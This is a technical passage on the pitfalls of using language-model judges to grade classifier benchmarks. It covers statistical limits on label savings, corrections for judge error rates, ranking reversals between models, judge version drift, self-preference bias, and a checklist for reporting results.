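There is a limit to how much any correction can gain from a judge. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025), in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier*, measure the gain as the number of random human labels that would be equally precise without the judge, divided by the number used with it. They proved that for a judge with yes-or-no verdicts, no unbiased method can gain more than

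1 ÷ (1 − ρ²)

where ρ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the human ones. PPI++ reaches this limit when the judge has scored a very large number of answers.

Their main result is that if a judge agrees with people on at least half of the answers, but no more often than the evaluated model is correct, then ρ² is at most 0.5. Such a judge can't cut the number of human labels required by more than half.

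If 90% of a model's answers are correct, a judge that accepts every answer will agree with human labelers 90% of the time. A judge therefore has to agree with them more often than that to help much in finding the wrong answers.

Dorner and colleagues also calculated the largest possible gain on two benchmarks. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, they used one model's answers as the key for grading another. On MT-Bench, they used GPT-4 in place of the human experts. The gain stayed below two except when leading models judged Llama 2 7B, a much weaker model. It was often well below two, especially on MMLU.

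The limit is higher when judging is easier than the task itself, which may be true for a judge that sees the reference label. If the judge makes half as many mistakes as the model, the largest possible gain rises from a factor of two to a factor of four. The invented judge agrees with people on 84% of answers, while model A is right on 65%, so the factor-of-two limit doesn't apply. Even so, ρ² is only 0.43, so the largest possible gain is a factor of 1.75, and 200 human labels with this judge are worth at most about 350 without it.

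Adding up the groups gives a more precise estimate because it uses exact match as well as the judge, and because the answers people label aren't chosen at random. With 200 labels, the estimate is as precise as one from about 2,900 randomly chosen labels. Using exact match without the judge would already match the precision of 2,600 random labels.

### When to label by hand

The judge is unnecessary if people can check every answer that exact match rejects. For model A, a program can reject the 350 answers that name another label, so people need to read only the other 50. The resulting score needs no correction and has no margin of error for these 1,000 texts, although another set of texts would give a slightly different score.

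If there are too many answers for people to check them all, whether to use a judge depends on how good it is and how much labels cost. The hypothetical judge saves about 150 of 350 labels when people label a random sample of answers. It is worth using only if building and checking it costs less than those 150 labels.

The requirements are stricter for the Rogan-Gladen estimator. According to Lee and colleagues, a judge with equal sensitivity and specificity must exceed about 85% on both before the corrected score can be more precise than the same number of human labels alone. Even at 90%, it is more precise only when the true accuracy is between about 17% and 83%, and many classifiers score above that range. None of the seven judges that Lee and colleagues tested on comparisons of chatbot replies met the condition, though GPT-4.1-mini did on another benchmark.

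Asking the same judge repeatedly is a poor substitute for human labels. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, Zhang and Martinez (2025) had each of seven models judge ten times whether each answer agreed with a reference. On a test where about half the answers were correct, the ten verdicts contained only as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent ones, because a judge that was wrong about an answer tended to be wrong every time.

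People should also label by hand when they need to know which answers are correct, for example to study a classifier's mistakes. A correction can lower the score in the invented example from 80% to 65%, but it doesn't identify the 155 wrong answers that the judge accepted.

A stricter judge helps more than a better formula. If the hypothetical judge had a sensitivity and a specificity of 95%, the largest possible gain would rise from 1.75 to almost 5, and 200 human labels would be equivalent to nearly 1,000. When the judge is lenient towards neighbouring labels, the first human labels are therefore better used to test a new prompt than to correct the old score. The final correction then needs new human labels that were not used to choose the prompt.

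## Comparing models and reporting the result

A lenient judge might seem harmless when the aim is only to find the better of two models, because it is lenient towards both. If its sensitivity and specificity are the same for both models, it does keep them in the right order. The earlier formula for judged accuracy then gives

difference in judged accuracy = J × difference in true accuracy

where J is Youden's J, or sensitivity + specificity − 1. With a J of 0.55, a true lead of 5 points shows up as 2.7 points, so the lead looks smaller but the better model still comes first.

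A judge that applies the same standard to every answer can still have different error rates for different models, because each model makes a different mix of mistakes.

### A worse model with a higher score

Suppose a second classifier, model B, labels the emotions in the same 1,000 texts that model A labelled in the original version of the invented example. The same judge grades model B's answers and accepts each kind of answer at the same rate as before, including 60% of the neighbouring labels.

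| Invented data | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Reference label | 600 | 560 |
| Synonym of the reference label | 50 | 40 |
| Neighbouring label | 250 | 380 |
| Distant label | 100 | 20 |
| Exact-match accuracy (%) | 60 | 56 |
| True accuracy (%) | 65 | 60 |
| Judged accuracy (%) | 80 | 82.5 |
| Inflation (points) | 15.5 | 22.9 |

Model B makes 50 more mistakes than model A but gets the higher judged score. In nearly all its mistakes, B picks the neighbouring label, which the judge often accepts. This inflates B's score by 7.4 points more than A's, which outweighs B's 5-point deficit in true accuracy.

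The ranking depends on how lenient the judge is. If it accepted fewer than about 41% of neighbouring labels, model A would come first.

Exact match ranks the two models correctly here, but it would not if model B had given the exact label instead of its 40 synonyms. The models would then tie at 60%, although model A would still be more accurate.

The two published scores are enough for a rough check. If exact matches are always correct and the judge rejects few correct answers, a model's true accuracy lies between its exact-match score and its judged score. That range is 60% to 80% for model A and 56% to 82.5% for model B. The ranges overlap almost completely, so these scores can't show which model is better. The ranking would be clear if one model's exact-match score were higher than the other's judged score.

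### Correcting one model with another's error rates

Human labels are expensive, so it is tempting to measure the judge's error rates on one model's answers and reuse them for the next model. With model A's error rates, the Rogan-Gladen estimator gives model B

(0.825 + 0.557 − 1) ÷ 0.549 = 69.5%

The correction gives the right figure, 60%, when it uses model B's own error rates, a sensitivity of 99.3% and a specificity of 42.75%. Reusing model A's rates instead increases model B's false lead from 2.5 points to 4.5, because the shared correction divides the difference between the judged scores by J. This division can enlarge a lead but can't reverse it.

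Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, derives the size of the error. In the terms of the invented example,

error in B's score = [θ × (B's sensitivity − A's) − (1 − θ) × (B's specificity − A's)] ÷ A's J

where θ is model B's true accuracy. Here the judge's sensitivity is almost the same for both models, but its specificity is 13 points lower for model B. The formula gives an error of 9.5 points.

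Fiedler also simulated pairs of models whose true accuracies differed by 5 points. Intervals that used the same error rates for both models missed the true difference too often, even when J differed by only 0.05 between the models. When J was 0.3 for one model and 0.6 for the other, correcting with shared error rates was less accurate than not correcting. PPI++ with labels for each model's own answers gave intervals that contained the true difference about 95% of the time in all these simulations.

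The same problem appeared with real models. Fiedler compared Gemma 3 12B with Qwen 2.5 7B on four subjects from MMLU-Pro, which has an answer key showing which answers are correct. Two judges read each model's reasoning, without its final answer or a reference, and decided whether the reasoning led to the correct option. The table shows Gemma 3's lead over Qwen 2.5 in points. For the shared correction, Fiedler measured the judge's error rates only on Qwen 2.5's answers. PPI++ used the same total number of labels, split between the two models.

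| Subject | Judge | True lead | Uncorrected | Shared correction | PPI++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Mistral Large | +0.3 | −4.6 | −8.9 | −0.9 |
| Mathematics | Gemma 4 31B | +0.3 | −3.8 | −5.7 | −0.8 |
| Biology | Mistral Large | +4.8 | −12.7 | −33.0 | +14.9 |
| Biology | Gemma 4 31B | +4.8 | −11.5 | −21.8 | +13.7 |
| Law | Mistral Large | +2.6 | +2.5 | +12.6 | +1.1 |
| Law | Gemma 4 31B | +2.6 | −4.0 | −8.1 | +1.0 |
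| Engineering | Mistral Large | +1.2 | +9.3 | +20.8 | +4.4 |
| Engineering | Gemma 4 31B | +1.2 | +1.2 | +2.9 | +5.5 |

The uncorrected scores ranked the wrong model first in five of the eight comparisons. The shared correction fixed none of these and moved every estimate further from the truth. In biology with Mistral Large, the corrected 95% interval ran from −49 to −19 points, which would have made a reader confident that the better model was much worse.

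The ranking in biology reversed mainly because the judges rejected many of Gemma 3's correct answers, not because they were lenient. They accepted about 98% of Qwen 2.5's correct answers but only 75% of Gemma 3's. A judge can therefore reverse a ranking by being too strict with one model's style of explanation, as well as by being too lenient.

PPI++ ranked the models correctly in biology but overestimated the lead. When a judge is this poor, PPI++ relies almost entirely on the human labels, so the overestimate probably comes from which questions happened to be in the calibration set.

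Two of the uncorrected estimates were almost exactly right, but only by luck. In law, Mistral Large overrated both models by similar amounts, so its errors mostly cancelled when the models were compared. The other judge's errors on the same answers didn't cancel, and it ranked the wrong model first.

These judges had a harder task than comparing an answer with a reference label, so such large errors may be less common in classification. But their J ranged from 0.09 to 0.67, which includes the invented judge's values of 0.55 for model A and 0.42 for model B.

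### Checking whether error rates can be shared

Before trusting a corrected comparison, Fiedler proposes checking that J is high enough for each model and that the difference in J between the models, ΔJ, is close to zero. Both checks need confidence intervals. In biology, ΔJ was about −0.3 and its interval excluded zero for both judges, a clear warning against trusting the corrected comparison.

Passing the second check doesn't prove that sharing a correction is safe. In mathematics, the intervals for ΔJ included zero, yet the shared correction still gave Qwen 2.5 a lead that didn't exist.

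In the invented example, the true ΔJ between models A and B is 0.13. With 200 random labels for each model, the margin of error is about 0.16, so the check would usually miss the difference. A typical interval would exclude zero only with more than 300 labels per model. That many labels would be enough to correct each model with its own error rates, so sharing rates between models would save little.

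As before, checking by hand is easier in this example. Once a program has rejected the wrong labels, people can get the correct scores without a judge by reading only 50 synonyms from model A and 40 from model B.

The margin of error should account for the fact that both models answered the same texts. If the two scores came from separate sets of 1,000 texts, the margin on their difference would be about 4.2 points. If both models answered the same 1,000 texts, and only model A was right on 100, only model B was right on 50, and they were both right or both wrong on the rest, the margin would be about 2.4 points. It is smaller because texts on which the models do equally well add nothing to the difference. For corrected scores, Fiedler recommends the bootstrap, which recalculates the result on many random resamples of the data. Each resample should keep the two models' answers to the same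 text together.

### When the conclusion survives a change of grader

Some comparisons give the same result under a strict grader and a lenient one. In *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification*, Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues (2026) tested a method for finding mistakes in mathematical proofs. A language model rewrites the proof as small self-contained parts and checks each one separately. The baseline is a model that reads the whole proof at once.

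The researchers knew which theorem or lemma the authors had later corrected in each of 100 research papers. An LLM judge decided whether a reported error location matched the corrected theorem or lemma. If the correction was to Theorem 1, naming the theorem counted as a match under both the strict and inclusive rules, but naming a step inside its proof counted only under the inclusive rule.

On a subset of 35 problems, the new method beat the baseline under both rules, and by more under the strict one, so the inclusive rule wasn't the source of its lead. However, a language model applied both rules, and its mistakes could still have affected the comparison. When the researchers checked eight matches that a judge had accepted on a different benchmark, they disagreed with two.

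Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026) had more mixed results in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*. They tested whether a language model finds more errors in a text when it can also see the source material. A second model, the matcher, decided whether each error the first model reported was one that people had marked.

When the researchers replaced the matcher with a stricter one on news summaries, the share of marked errors that counted as found fell from 96% to 75% without the source and from 91% to 72% with it. The first matcher's leniency had raised the two results by similar amounts, 21 and 19 points, so it changed the gap between them by only 2 points.

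On answers based on retrieved passages, the matcher's effect didn't cancel out when comparing results with and without the source. With the original matcher, seeing the source raised the share of errors the model found from 65% to 91%. The researchers also used a "strict" method that gave credit when a complaint quoted text overlapping the marked error. Under that method, the model found 95% of errors without the source and 92% with it, so the benefit disappeared.

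The strict overlap method gave the model without the source more credit than the other method did, because that model quoted a lot of text and its quotations often overlapped errors it hadn't identified. Another matcher from a different company closely reproduced the original results, which suggests that the overlap method was at fault. Kumar and colleagues based their main conclusion on measurements that needed neither method.

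The comparison therefore depends on whether a change of grader affects both models equally, not on whether the new grader is stricter overall. In the second case, the two methods agreed on 94% of the marked errors when the model saw the source but on only 70% when it didn't, which was already a warning sign. The equivalent check in a classification benchmark is to compare the gap between exact-match and judged accuracy for each model. In the invented example, the gap is 20 points for model A and 26.5 for model B. Unequal gaps don't show which model the judge overrates, but they help in deciding which answers to read first.

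### When the judge changes

Comparisons also fail when different versions of a judge grade the two models. Suppose an update makes the invented judge accept 30% of neighbouring labels instead of 60%. Model A then scores 72.5% and model B 71.1%, so the better model leads again. But comparing model A's new score with model B's old one would put model B 10 points ahead.

Updating the judge model changes scores. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) compared Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 4.6 as judges of chatbot answers, and about 5 of 45 pairs of models changed order. In *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), a study of essay scoring, all five changes of judge version made the grading harsher or more lenient, and the direction varied even within one model family. A newer judge isn't always more accurate. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) describes an earlier audit in which only one upgrade, from a very small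 Qwen3 model to a slightly larger one, reliably improved accuracy.

A judge that runs on a company's servers can also change without notice. In *QuantiBias* (2026), a Gemini judge sorted 150 answers into categories, then sorted them again a day later. One category lost 24 of its 75 answers and gained none, although the researchers had changed nothing. They then used one fixed version of the judge and regraded the affected answers in a single round.

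Fixing the judge's version doesn't make its verdicts fully repeatable. When *Pinned and Still Unstable* repeated the same comparisons with a fixed version, one of the two Claude judges changed about 5% of its verdicts and the other about 15%. Such random changes partly cancel in an average over many items, but they can still change the order of models with close scores.

None of these studies used category labels, so the changes could be smaller in benchmarks that do. The safest practice is to save every model's answers and regrade all of them whenever the judge changes.

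### When a model grades its own answers

Judges often favour their own answers when those answers are long. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), eight models ranked their own and one another's answers to medical questions. Each placed its own answer higher than the other judges did, by 1.22 positions on average.

Part of such a difference may not be bias, because a model that gets a hard question wrong is also likely to misjudge other answers to it. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) therefore compares how a judge treats its own wrong answer with how it treats a wrong answer from an equally capable model, and counts only the extra preference for its own answer as bias.

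Familiar wording doesn't seem to fully explain why judges prefer their own answers. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) compared answers that were similarly predictable to the judge. The self-preference ratio, where 1 means no preference, was 1.48 on programming tasks but only 1.03 on medical ones. On programming tasks, the preference was stronger when the judge identified the answer as its own.

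This kind of favouritism can hardly affect one-word labels. If the judge receives only the reference label and the answer "annoyance", its input is the same whichever model wrote the answer. But a judge can still favour its own answers indirectly if it accepts the same confusions it makes as a classifier.

Ranario and colleagues marked the scores that Gemma-4-31B gave itself so that readers could treat them with caution. A better solution is to use a judge that isn't among the models being compared. Using a judge from another company may help further, but it doesn't replace measuring the judge's error rates on each model's answers.

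### What to report

Published papers often leave out the details that readers need to interpret a judge's verdicts. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Agreement Metrics for LLM-as-Judge Evaluation*, examined 24 papers and found that researchers almost never presented their handling of ties, refusals and invalid verdicts as a deliberate choice. Their checklist and Fiedler's both support several items in this list:

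1. Report exact-match accuracy and judged accuracy for every model. The two scores show how much depends on the judge, and a gap that varies between models is a warning that the ranking may depend on it too.

2. State the rule for correctness, including whether neighbouring labels and generic answers ever get credit. Without it, nobody can say which of the judge's verdicts are mistakes.

3. Publish the label list with its definitions and any labels treated as equivalent, and say whether the classifier and the judge saw it. Readers need the list to find overlapping labels and to work out what random guessing would score.

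4. Give the judge's exact version, its full prompt and settings, and the date of grading. Small changes in any of these can alter the verdicts, and a company may later withdraw or update the model.

5. Describe the checked sample: how many answers it contains, how they were chosen, which models wrote them, who checked them and how often the checkers agreed. A sample of easy mistakes makes a lenient judge look strict.

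6. Report the judge's error rates for each model, with the counts behind them. Rao and Callison-Burch point out that agreement and kappa stay the same if the two error counts change places. A judge that gave 65% when the truth was 80% could therefore have the same agreement and kappa as the invented judge, which gives model A 80% when the truth is 65%. Adding several correlation coefficients doesn't help, because for yes-or-no verdicts the common ones are all the same number.

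7. List the pairs of labels that the judge most often accepts for each other, with counts for each model. In the invented example, neighbouring labels account for 228 of the 229 wrong answers from model B that the judge accepts. Readers who consider a pair interchangeable can also use the counts to recalculate the scores.

8. Say how many verdicts were missing, unreadable or undecided, and how they affected the score. Suppose the judge's replies were unreadable for 50 of the 800 answers from model A that it would otherwise have accepted. Leaving those answers out gives 78.9%, while counting them as rejected gives 75%. That difference is larger than the 2.5 points between the two models' judged scores. Whoever runs the benchmark should choose one treatment in advance and apply it to every model.
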